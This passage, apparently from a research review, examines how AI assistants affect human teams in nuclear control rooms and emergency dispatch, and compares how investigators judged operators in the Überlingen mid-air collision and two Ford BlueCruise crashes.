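- At Halden, Bye's 2026 paper discusses how to analyse the safety of people working with AI but reports no crew trial. The Halden Project (2024) describes its recent experiments on automation failure as small studies with single operators.
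- At Idaho National Laboratory, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers and found that nobody had studied how the particular risks of nuclear work affect trust in language models. Their own experiments, still under way at the time, compare students with laboratory staff.
- In South Korea, Jang and Koo (2025), in *Functional Requirements of an Intelligent Decision Support System Prototype in Korean NPPs*, describe an assistant that gives advice but cannot operate anything. They plan to test it on a simulator of a Korean reactor.

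The nearest experiment comes from the chemical industry. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) studied 92 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They were split into four groups of 23, each with a different kind of support, and one group had an AI assistant. The participants' average age was 25, and only some knew anything about control rooms, so the results would be weak evidence about an experienced crew with a supervisor and an adviser.

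Cho and Lee designed a display that shows whether the plant meets the conditions for starting a procedure and how long remains before the reactor shuts down automatically. It is also meant to offer several possible diagnoses instead of one, with a confidence level for each, but the screen first shows only the top diagnosis, in a yellow panel. The operator has to select it to see the alternatives, and a hurried crew might never do so. Researchers could test this in a crew trial by making the top diagnosis wrong in some runs and recording who opened the list, who objected and whether the supervisor changed course.

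As with the air traffic simulations, even a perfect result would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 12 crews all caught the wrong diagnosis, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Bye notes that AI engineers may be content with 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. No trial with people can demonstrate a rate that low, so the plant's safety case has to rest on something other than the assistant.

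### Checking AI against rules and physics

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) asked regulators, plant companies and developers what that something might be. They met in a regulatory sandbox, which *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) describes as a safe setting for working through an invented but realistic case. In their case, an AI looked for anomalies in live plant data.

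Participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's International RegLab Project concluded that an AI's explanation of its output is not enough where safety is at stake. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they discussed checking the AI's findings against fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI as a second opinion alongside conventional methods. Either would preserve defence in depth, the nuclear principle that preventing an accident should never depend on a single barrier. The agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says the participants also wanted measurable and auditable justifications.

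Their case is persuasive, and PRO-AID's mistakes support it. An AI can give a fluent explanation when its answer is right for the wrong reasons, and presumably when its answer is wrong too. A physics model tests the answer itself, because energy has to balance regardless of the explanation. But one faulty sensor can cause errors in both the AI and the physics model if no other instrument contradicts it, just as one faulty screen can mislead two pilots. Some AI findings also can't be checked with any available physics model, and a plant that ignored all of them would lose part of the benefit of AI.

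A plant therefore needs a rule for when the two methods disagree. For an early warning, it could send someone to look whenever either method indicates a problem, and accept some wasted trips. If the AI suggests that the plant can safely run closer to its limits, the plant should require both methods to agree. The participants insisted especially on separate barriers in this second case.

They also worried that access to real-time data could shift legal responsibility or regulators' expectations. Nuclear law generally makes the company that holds the licence responsible for safety. Suppose a regulator could see the same live data and AI alerts as the plant, and an alert stayed on for two hours before an accident. The company might argue that the regulator knew and did not object. The regulator might reply that it had access to thousands of signals and no duty to watch them. An advance agreement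 could settle who must monitor the feed and respond to it, and whether silence counts as approval.

### How a corrective action programme would record the AI

Every American nuclear plant must have a corrective action programme, a system for finding and fixing problems ranging from a dripping valve to a serious operating error.

1. Whoever notices a problem writes a condition report.
2. Senior staff decide whether the affected equipment can still do its safety job, and rank the report by importance.
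3. Staff fix minor problems directly. For serious ones, they investigate the cause and look for ways to prevent a repeat.
4. The plant assigns each action to someone with a deadline, and checks later whether the most important ones worked.
5. Staff label the reports by type and cause so that they can spot trends. NRC inspectors review a selection.

The condition report, the first step in a review, could easily leave out an AI's part in an error. Suppose an assistant names thermocouple TC 119 when TC 117 is at fault, and a technician replaces TC 119. The report might say only that the technician replaced the wrong thermocouple, and give "inadequate verification" as the cause. That would be accurate, but nobody searching the reports later would learn that an assistant was involved.

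A useful report would identify the assistant and its exact version, and include the question, the data and documents behind the answer, and the answer as the crew saw it. It should keep the physics tool's result separate from the language model's text, since either could have introduced the error. It should also include any earlier conversation, because PRO-AID can carry previous answers into the next one. Jang and Koo's prototype is designed to track model versions, collect logs and display the model's confidence, which would provide some of this information. The crew would have to add what they did with the advice and whether they had already reached the same conclusion.

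"The AI was wrong" is a poor way to record the cause, because it doesn't identify anything the plant can correct. The contributing factors might be that the fault was missing from the tool's list, that the display hid the second candidate, or that the supplier had changed the model without repeating the old tests. Each of these suggests an action and someone to carry it out.

Plants would also need reports of bad advice that did no harm. If 20 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong and the crew catches 18, a plant that records only the consequences will count two errors and underestimate the error rate by a factor of ten. It also will not notice if crews start to catch fewer. Han and Kim recommend monitoring both human and AI performance during operation, using the results in corrective actions and then checking that people still perform well. Crews are unlikely to file all those reports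 by hand, so the assistant should have a button that marks an answer as wrong and saves the details.

An error in one plant's records can mislead engineers at other plants. NIVA's search of past events includes IRIS, the industry's shared event database. If a plant files an AI's mistaken diagnosis in IRIS as an established cause, NIVA could later cite it to an engineer elsewhere. The engineer would find a genuine report behind the citation, so confirming that the source exists would not reveal the mistake.

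## AI that listens to emergency calls

Emergency medicine has a randomised trial of an AI assistant with working operators and real emergencies, which the nuclear industry still lacks. Between September 2018 and December 2019, software in Copenhagen listened to calls to 112, the European emergency number, and alerted the call-taker when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that the software recognised more arrests than the call-takers did, but that showing them its alerts made no significant difference to their recognition of arrests.

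A call-taker who recognises a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR) while the ambulance is on its way. Every minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival, as Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) note in *To explain or not to explain?*. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) report in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* that Copenhagen's call-takers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests.

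### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's call-takers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. Every second during a call, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, a computer randomly either showed a conspicuous alert on the call-taker's main screen or only recorded the alert.

The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the software processed only 169,049 because its undersized servers kept failing. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, of which 5,242 were randomised. Most of the alerts were false, and the researchers later excluded them, along with repeat calls, calls in which someone had already started CPR and a few other groups. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

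| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Call-taker started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of these differences is statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the counts, the true effect on recognition could be between a loss of 2 percentage points and a gain of 7, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The same call-takers handled calls with visible alerts and calls with hidden ones. If the alerts taught them what to listen for, they would have done better on the calls with hidden alerts too, which would have narrowed the gap.

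The 22 cardiac arrests that call-takers missed with the alert on the screen are harder to explain, because the software had correctly identified them.

### Why the alerts changed so little

One reason is that the alerts came late. On average they appeared about 80 seconds into the call, and call-takers recognised the arrest 20 seconds later. When the software hid the alert, they recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Many alerts probably arrived while the call-taker was already asking the question that would identify the arrest. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a Swedish study with a similar lead, in which the software took a median of 72 seconds and the call-takers 94. These figures include a few calls in which the software was minutes ahead.

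There was also little room for improvement. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, the gap between software and call-takers in their earlier study. But call-takers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even a perfect assistant could have added only 9.5 points. Across all 1,110 arrests in the processed calls, call-takers recognised 77.5% and the software 85.0%. The call-takers' rate was probably higher in the trial because only calls the software had flagged could enter it, and arrests that the software recognises are often clear to call-takers too. The trial therefore excluded the arrests that the software missed, where call-takers may have needed the most help.

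False alarms gave call-takers a reason to ignore the alerts. The software raised an alert in 2.6% of calls without a cardiac arrest. Because arrests made up only 0.7% of all calls, this produced about 4,400 false alerts, against some 940 true ones, so fewer than one alert in five was correct. Call-takers also had no quick way to tell a true alert from a false one. Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, point out that the alert didn't show which part of the conversation had triggered it or the software's level of confidence.

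The rule for responding to alerts was also weak. According to Amann and colleagues, the call-taker had to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then disregard the alert. According to Blomberg and colleagues, the call-taker could ignore the alert outright, but had to send an ambulance and a doctor's car at once if they accepted it. Since the published descriptions differ, the rule may also have been unclear to some of the staff on shift, and the researchers concluded that they should have trained the call-takers more. Their paper doesn't report how often call-takers asked the two questions, so we can't tell whether the check failed in the 22 missed calls or never took place.

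Someone reviewing such a call would have the recording, the time of the alert and the call-taker's response, which is more evidence than most of the cases so far would leave. But the reviewer also knows that the patient was in cardiac arrest, and so sees a correct warning that somebody ignored, when the call-taker was responding to a kind of warning that was wrong four times out of five. It is fairer to ask whether the call-taker put the two questions to the caller, which takes seconds, than whether they believed the alert.

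### Four conditions for a useful alert

An alert improves the team's result only if it is correct, tells the operator something new, comes early enough and leads the operator to act. Suppose a service handles 1,000 cardiac arrests. The first two shares below are roughly those found in the Copenhagen trial, and the other two are illustrative.

| Condition | Share | Arrests remaining |
|---|---|---|
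| The AI flags the arrest | 85% | 850 |
| The call-taker would otherwise have missed it | 10% | 85 |
| The alert comes early enough | 80% | 68 |
| The call-taker acts on it | One third | 23 |

An assistant that detects 85% of arrests thus changes the outcome of the call in about 2% of them. The last two shares, 80% and one third, are at least plausible. Without alerts, call-takers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the trial, and with alerts they missed 22. Taken at face value, the alerts prevented 8 of 30 misses, or 27%, which matches the product of the two shares.

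If the developers raise the detection rate from 85% to 95%, the total rises from 23 to 25. If call-takers act on two thirds of the useful alerts instead of one third, it rises from 23 to 45. Developers tend to work on the detection rate because they can measure it on old recordings.

The calculation should also include false alerts. At Copenhagen's rate, 850 correct alerts come with about 3,900 false ones, or some 170 for each additional arrest recognised. If the two questions take ten seconds, call-takers spend about half an hour on false alerts for each additional arrest, which is a small amount of time for a chance to save a life. Sending a full response to every alert takes more resources. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that full compliance with the alerts would have caught 54 more arrests across both groups and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, or 28 for each additional arrest.

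The calculation assumes that call-takers believe the useful alerts as readily as the rest, which is probably too generous. An alert adds most when the caller's words have pointed the call-taker away from a cardiac arrest, which is also when the call-taker has most reason to doubt it. A 2023 analysis of the software's errors, which Lee and colleagues also summarise, linked missed arrests to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers. All of these mislead people too, so the software is a less independent check than its accuracy suggests.

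A Norwegian project tries to get around this by giving the AI information that the operator doesn't have. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, combined the words of each call with the patient's hospital history and prescriptions. In a separate analysis, the model flagged nine of 14 strokes that operators in Bergen had failed to suspect. Fourteen calls are far too few to give a reliable rate, but this is the right test because it counts only what the AI would add. The model also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the calls without a stroke. If strokes make up about 1% of calls, that would mean 25 false alerts for every true one, so the developers will have to tune the model before live use.

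### What trials and services have done since

Copenhagen put its system into routine use in autumn 2020, after the trial ended and shortly before its results appeared. There has been little research since. Lee and colleagues looked for studies published up to August 2026 and found 18, only two of them randomised trials. Eleven of the others developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of the eleven tested it independently elsewhere.

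The second randomised trial had a better result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) worked with two Swedish centres on a different problem, deciding whom to help first when several low-priority patients are waiting and one ambulance comes free. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher made the decision after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

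With the AI's advice, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient who turned out to be sickest, judged by vital signs, in 68.3% of 660 cases, compared with 62.5% of 585 cases without it. Random choice would have done so in 55.7%. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the AI's choice 80.9% of the time when they could see that choice and 54.0% when they couldn't, so the advice changed what they did.

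The design probably explains much of the contrast with Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice themselves when they had to choose between patients. The advice could not be a false alarm in the usual sense, because one of the patients would get the ambulance anyway.

The result is fragile, though. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. They acknowledge that filling in the missing data with a different random seed can change whether the result is statistically significant. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the draw when they got no advice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high. The trial measured which patients got the ambulance first and did not measure survival.

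The Swedish trial also tested a remedy suggested by Copenhagen's experience: the screen used colour to show whether the AI was confident. The AI chose the sickest patient 78.5% of the time when it was confident and 67.4% when it was not. Dispatchers followed it almost equally often, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time, so they apparently did not use the colour to decide when to overrule it. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have raised the share of correct choices to 72.2%, which means the overrides made the choices slightly worse on average. That result applies to low-priority patients and this particular model, so it would be a poor argument for removing the override.

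Some services have adopted such software without waiting for better evidence. The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026) reports that the city's fire department uses software from Corti on medical calls, and that experts have raised questions about transparency, privacy and accountability. The department's assistant chief, Chris Lombard, told the paper that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" (also reported by EMS1, a trade news site), and Corti says much the same. Copenhagen's call-takers also had full authority, but that did not make the alerts useful. Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls count as high-risk.

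### From the caller to the hospital

Once an emergency is recognised, the call-taker's understanding of it still has to reach the ambulance crew and then the hospital. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians, 19 of whom described the message changing with every retelling, a pattern the clinicians compared to the children's game of telephone.

Some information is lost because callers are frightened, and some because of the categories that dispatchers must use. One clinician said that a hurt toe and an amputation both arrive as "injury major". The same clinician had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found a patient in cardiac arrest. Another described hearing over the radio that a patient was unresponsive, then reading in the notes seconds later that it was a seizure. Crews learn not to trust any of this information until they have seen the patient.

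*Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* describes commercial systems, still under investigation, that listen to emergency calls, suggest questions and write the case notes. In Copenhagen, call-takers can send written notes to the crew after the ambulance has left, according to *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*. They could send an AI summary the same way.

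Whether an AI summary of an emergency call helps depends on which details it keeps. In a hypothetical call, a woman says that her husband has collapsed and is "making snoring noises, so I think he's breathing". The summary "male, collapsed, breathing" looks complete, but it states her guess as fact and omits the noises that led to it. Noisy gasping can follow a cardiac arrest, so a paramedic who read her own words might suspect one and carry the defibrillator in first.

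The mistake could then spread to other documents. If software also used the call notes to draft the crew's report, and the report to draft the message to the hospital, a nurse would find "breathing" in three documents. The nurse might reasonably take them as three observations, although all three came from one worried guess. When the crew heard "unresponsive" and read "seizures", the contradiction at least alerted them to a problem. If one AI summary fed every channel, they would lose that warning, as would two flight planners who both relied on SMART's forecast. Hou and colleagues recommend keeping radio, phone and screen as separate channels, partly for this kind of resilience. A summary could also show who said each thing, when they said it, and whether anyone had confirmed it.

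The case for AI is stronger when ambulance crews hand patients over to the hospital. Crews often describe from memory how they found the patient, what they did and in what order, after treating the patient and sometimes after a long drive. The nurse may be only half listening, and a radio message sent ahead can fail because the ambulance was under a bridge. A timed record of events and treatments would help, and the crew could correct it because it covers what they did themselves. The clinicians asked for transcription, automatic recording of times and help with reports. However, the researchers had told them to imagine an AI that was always accurate, so these requests are better evidence of where crews need help than of what today's software can do.

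Their doubts were about real software. Nineteen mentioned accuracy or invented output, and nine raised liability, including one who expected to be held personally responsible if an AI chose the wrong protocol. A timed record would also help crews to learn, because many don't hold a debrief, so only those present learn from an unusual call. Two clinicians feared that managers would use such records to second-guess decisions made under pressure, a worry airline pilots share about eye-tracking data.

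Even with better notes, colleagues still need to talk to each other directly. One paramedic wanted a helicopter for a critical patient in a remote area, but could reach the approaching colleague only through a third person, and the colleague refused. An AI could have relayed the findings more exactly, but the colleague would still have needed to ask questions, and the paramedic would still have needed to argue for the helicopter.

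### Where people look when an AI advises them

Reading an AI's advice takes attention away from other things, which at an emergency scene may include the patient. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) measured this effect with an eye tracker. Thirteen people from Oklahoma State University played a computer game in which they searched rooms for victims, avoided fire and found keys to locked doors. Victims lost health with every step the player took. Each person played three rounds of up to 15 minutes in random order, two with a language model's guidance and one without.

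In the guided rounds, a player could press a key to see the victims' health for five seconds and get text directions, such as which victim to go to next. Players scored more points and rescued more victims per step with the guidance, but didn't save significantly more victims in total. Some of the benefit may have come from the health display, which appeared only with the guidance, rather than from the language model's advice.

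The researchers divided the players into "experts" and "novices" by how well the players had tracked moving objects and found shapes in a cluttered picture beforehand. Neither task measures experience of rescue work. With guidance, both groups looked less at the game and more at the chat window, but the experts' attention to the game fell only about 40% as much as the novices'. The experts also moved their eyes around more. Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret this as a habit of checking the advice against the scene, and the novices' behaviour as passive reliance.

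That is plausible, but the language model never gave deliberately wrong advice, so nobody knows whether the experts would have caught an error. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they played. The researchers plan to add incorrect and conflicting advice, which would show whether the people who kept looking also noticed the bad advice.

An AI that speaks could help ambulance crews. Hou and colleagues found that nearly all of the crews' current equipment needs their eyes and hands, and that many of the uses they wanted for AI could work by sound. Speech is less suitable for call-takers, whose eyes are fairly free but who are listening to a frightened caller and could miss an important word if an AI spoke in their other ear.

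## How investigators have judged automated systems

Accident investigators judged people who followed or ignored a machine's advice long before anyone built an AI assistant for a cockpit. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew acted against a correct instruction from a collision-avoidance system, and 71 people died. Three people died in 2024 when two American drivers trusted a system that steered their cars. Investigators have finished both investigations, and they treated the operators, the machines and the organisations behind them differently.

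### The last minute over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots aboard was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Each aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. At that height, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

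The sequence below comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The BFU is Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 62 | The 757's copilot hands over the controls and goes to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. They are ten nautical miles apart. |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The instructor in command orders the descent before the message ends. |
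| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev, which is just starting down, and "descend" in the 757, whose captain complies within seconds. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" instruction. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 29 | The controller has had no answer and repeats the order. The instructor acknowledges it. |
| 20 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is to their right. It is to their left. |
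| 13 | The 757 crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller is dealing with a third aircraft and does not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev. The copilot points it out again. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

EUROCONTROL simulations showed that TCAS's first instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The controller's order came too late to keep the required distance, but the BFU found that it too would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the 757 would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed below it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A developer who measured only how often an assistant was right would miss this kind of failure.

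Nobody involved had all the relevant information. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The equipment could have sent its advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that function. The 757's captain could hear the controller's order to the Tupolev, but his own TCAS's "descend" instruction sounded during the last second of that order and took all his attention. His copilot was not yet wearing a headset.

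### What the German investigators made of it

The BFU found that TCAS had worked as designed, but it also considered whether the design needed to change. This version could reverse its instructions during an encounter only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost side by side, so they never met that condition. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and EUROCONTROL's analysis showed that it would have triggered a reversal and separated the aircraft, provided the 757 crew obeyed.

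The investigators listed the Tupolev crew's descent against a TCAS instruction as an immediate cause, and explained why experienced pilots might have chosen it. The crew's manual described controllers' instructions and the pilots' own lookout as the most important protection against collisions, with TCAS as an addition, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The pilots had learned about the system in classrooms and a parked aircraft, never in a simulator, and had never received a real advisory in flight.

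The five people in the cockpit also differed greatly in authority. A copilot with no official duties on that flight twice drew attention to the correct instruction. Crew resource management is meant to ensure that crews consider such remarks, but the instructor decided without consulting anyone, and the controller's second order cut the discussion short.

International rules gave the crew little help. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a conflict. There was a clear warning against manoeuvring contrary to an advisory, but it was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller's instructions had priority. The BFU concluded that the only workable rule was for pilots to follow the advisory at once and then tell the controller.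 A crew that receives an advisory has no better basis for a decision, and the system protects everyone only if all crews follow its advisories.

The controller's failure to notice the conflict in time was the other immediate cause. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations, with screens set to different scales, and moving between them to talk on two frequencies. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode that removed the visual conflict alert, and nobody had told him. It would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty. He tried seven times without success to call a nearby airport about a late arrival. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes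 before the collision but could not reach him in eleven attempts by phone.

The investigators concluded that the controller could not do all his tasks safely. Two people in the control room could have helped, but he did not know what they were there for. The risk manager at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, could not assess the night's technical work because nobody had told him about it. The report named Skyguide's staffing and the contradictory rules as systemic causes. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that Skyguide received the widest criticism and accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

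### The earlier near miss over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, the same conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller noticed that a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were converging. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but addressed the 747 instead, according to Aviation Safety Network. TCAS then issued "climb" to the 747 and "descend" to the DC-10. The 747's captain kept descending as the controller had ordered, while the DC-10 crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

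Both crews took evasive action at the last moment. The aircraft missed each other by about ten metres, according to a captain's estimate cited in Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*. The 747's manoeuvre injured 100 people on board, nine seriously, according to the final report of Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission.

The conflict was public knowledge well before Überlingen. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) covered an interim report that described the captain's descent against the warning system. That summer, FlightGlobal (2001) described the 747 crew's decision to ignore TCAS. But the commission completed its final report only on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Germany. It asked ICAO to state explicitly that pilots should comply with an advisory and to explain the danger of doing the opposite. Fullbrook (2002)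 reported the request and noted the strong parallels with Überlingen.

ICAO changed the rule only after the collision. It then told pilots to follow the advisory even when a controller's instruction contradicts it, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*. FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident* dates the change to November 2003, 16 months after the Japanese request. Had the commission made the same request in June 2001 and ICAO taken just as long, the new rule would have arrived in October 2002, still after the collision. An urgent warning to airlines could have reached crews sooner, but it might not have been enough for the Tupolev's pilots, whose manual already contained the prohibition and who had never practised following it.

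The Japanese commission said it was not assigning blame, as Annex 13 requires, but prosecutors brought a separate case. The courts upheld the convictions of the trainee and the supervisor in 2010. Fear of punishment had already weakened safety reporting in Zurich, where the BFU found that some controllers distrusted the company's internal reporting scheme because they thought managers might use reports against them.

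### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, steers, accelerates and brakes. In some conditions drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two crashes in which a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night. Its findings are in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

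On 24 February 2024, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. One car changed lanes quickly and avoided it, but a Ford behind that car hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70, and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking at the Ford's central display.

Eight days later, two cars were stopped in the left lane of a motorway work zone in Philadelphia. The driver ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone when it hit the rear car and pushed it into the other, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone.

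The data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the car before impact in either crash. The NTSB judged that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary car at night and at such speeds. A recent federal standard covers such situations.

**Drivers could easily avoid the monitoring system's alerts.** A camera tracked the driver's eyes, and the car gave an alert if they looked away from the road for too long, but even a brief glance forward restarted the timer. If the limit were five seconds, for example, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and glanced up for half a second would never get an alert, despite watching the road only 11% of the time. At the San Antonio speed, the car would travel about 134 metres during each four-second look away. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone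 held in the same line of sight.

No federal rule requires carmakers to record how such systems behave in a crash. The NTSB obtained some useful data, including the San Antonio driver's gaze in the last five seconds and a series of camera images from Philadelphia. But one of the San Antonio data feeds ended about five and a half minutes before the crash, and Ford's remote data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. Carmakers can therefore learn of crashes late, and the regulator's figures are probably incomplete. Nobody can reliably use those figures to calculate whether drivers crash more or less often with these systems than without them.

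The NTSB asked for federal performance standards, mandatory crash recording, automatic crash notification, monitoring that better detects distraction, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding. Ford replied that it would seriously consider the recommendations. It also stressed that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The investigators' question was broader than whether equipment had failed, and TCAS had no equipment failure at Überlingen either.

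### What carries over to a working team

These were lone drivers using conventional driver assistance. They had no colleague to challenge them, no professional training on the system and no agreed procedure for dividing the work. Unlike an AI assistant, BlueCruise also did not give them advice or explanations. The crashes are therefore weak evidence about how often a trained crew would stop checking an assistant.

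They are better evidence of how designers can mislead themselves when measuring attention. FOCUS, the cockpit assistant that tracks a pilot's eyes, removes its coloured box as soon as the pilot glances at the instrument. The NTSB found the same weakness in the Ford, although FOCUS is meant to guide startled pilots rather than check that bored ones are paying attention. A control room that logged a click or a glance as proof of checking would make the same mistake.

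A second person helps only if the team listens. Unlike the Ford drivers, the Tupolev crew had a colleague who noticed the problem and spoke up twice, but it made no difference.

### Who the findings were about

The two investigations covered much the same groups but gave them different weight.

| | Überlingen | BlueCruise crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against TCAS. The 757 crew acted correctly. | Both drivers were distracted and relied too much on the system. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired and speeding. |
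| Designer | TCAS worked as designed, but its maker's guide was unclear about priority. | Ford's monitoring was too lenient, and drivers could speed or switch off emergency braking. |
| Employer | The air traffic company left one controller alone. The Tupolev's operator had an ambiguous manual and no simulator training for TCAS. | No employer appears in the findings. |
| Regulator | International and national rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. | There was no duty to record data and no standard for driver monitoring. The road safety regulator had missed a legal deadline on technology against impaired driving. |

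The BFU included the rules and the air traffic company's management in its list of causes, under the heading "systemic". The NTSB issues a narrower statement of probable cause. In the Philadelphia case, that statement begins with the driver's failure to respond, then lists her speed as contributing, and ends with Ford, which integrated its speed management so poorly that the car could go far over the limit. The regulator's omissions appear in the findings and recommendations but not in the probable cause, so a reader who sees only that statement will think one driver and one company were almost entirely responsible.

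Format explains part of this difference, and the facts also justify some of it. A drunk driver doing 72 mph through a work zone bears more responsibility than a controller whose employer had left him alone with failing equipment. Newsday reported that prosecutors had charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case was still pending in March 2026. But a format that begins with the last person to act tends to make that person the moral crumple zone, even when the investigators have examined much more than that person's actions.

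### Does "overreliance" only rename human error?

The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver showed overreliance "through excess dependence and failure to properly monitor the system". A sceptic could object that this only describes the crash again, since any driver who hits a stationary car with the automation on has, by definition, depended on it too much and monitored it too little. If the driver had looked at the same screen and the Honda had not been there, nobody would have called the dependence excessive.

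The objection is right about the wording but leaves out how the automation changes a driver's behaviour. In an ordinary car, someone who looks at a screen most of the time will soon drift out of the lane, which warns them to look up. BlueCruise removes that warning by keeping the car in its lane, and a half-second glance at the road is enough to satisfy its monitoring. "Distraction" alone would not explain why the driver could look away so much for so long. In response to the finding, the NTSB directed its recommendations at Ford and federal agencies rather than just advising drivers to pay attention.

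The case for overreliance is weaker in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB concluded that the driver's distraction stemmed from overreliance on the system and misuse of it, but alcohol also makes people take risks, and drunk drivers hit stopped cars without any automation. Records showing that she used her phone far more with BlueCruise on than with it off, even when sober, would be better evidence, because alcohol would not explain that difference.

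In its investigation of the Überlingen collision, the BFU considered whether the 757's pilots had become over-reliant on automation and saw no sign of it, because they had used other sources of information throughout the flight. When TCAS issued its instruction, the pilots relied on it completely and had no time to check it, and the investigators judged that correct. To decide whether someone relied too much on a machine, investigators therefore have to compare that reliance with what the machine can do and what the person had been taught about it.

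The same standard applies to people who rely on a machine too little. The BFU looked for what had taught the Tupolev crew to put the controller first, instead of just calling it "underreliance". It found a manual, a gap in training and unclear rules, all of which somebody could correct. A finding of overreliance becomes useful in the same way, when investigators identify what encouraged the reliance, as the NTSB did with the glance timer and the speed settings.

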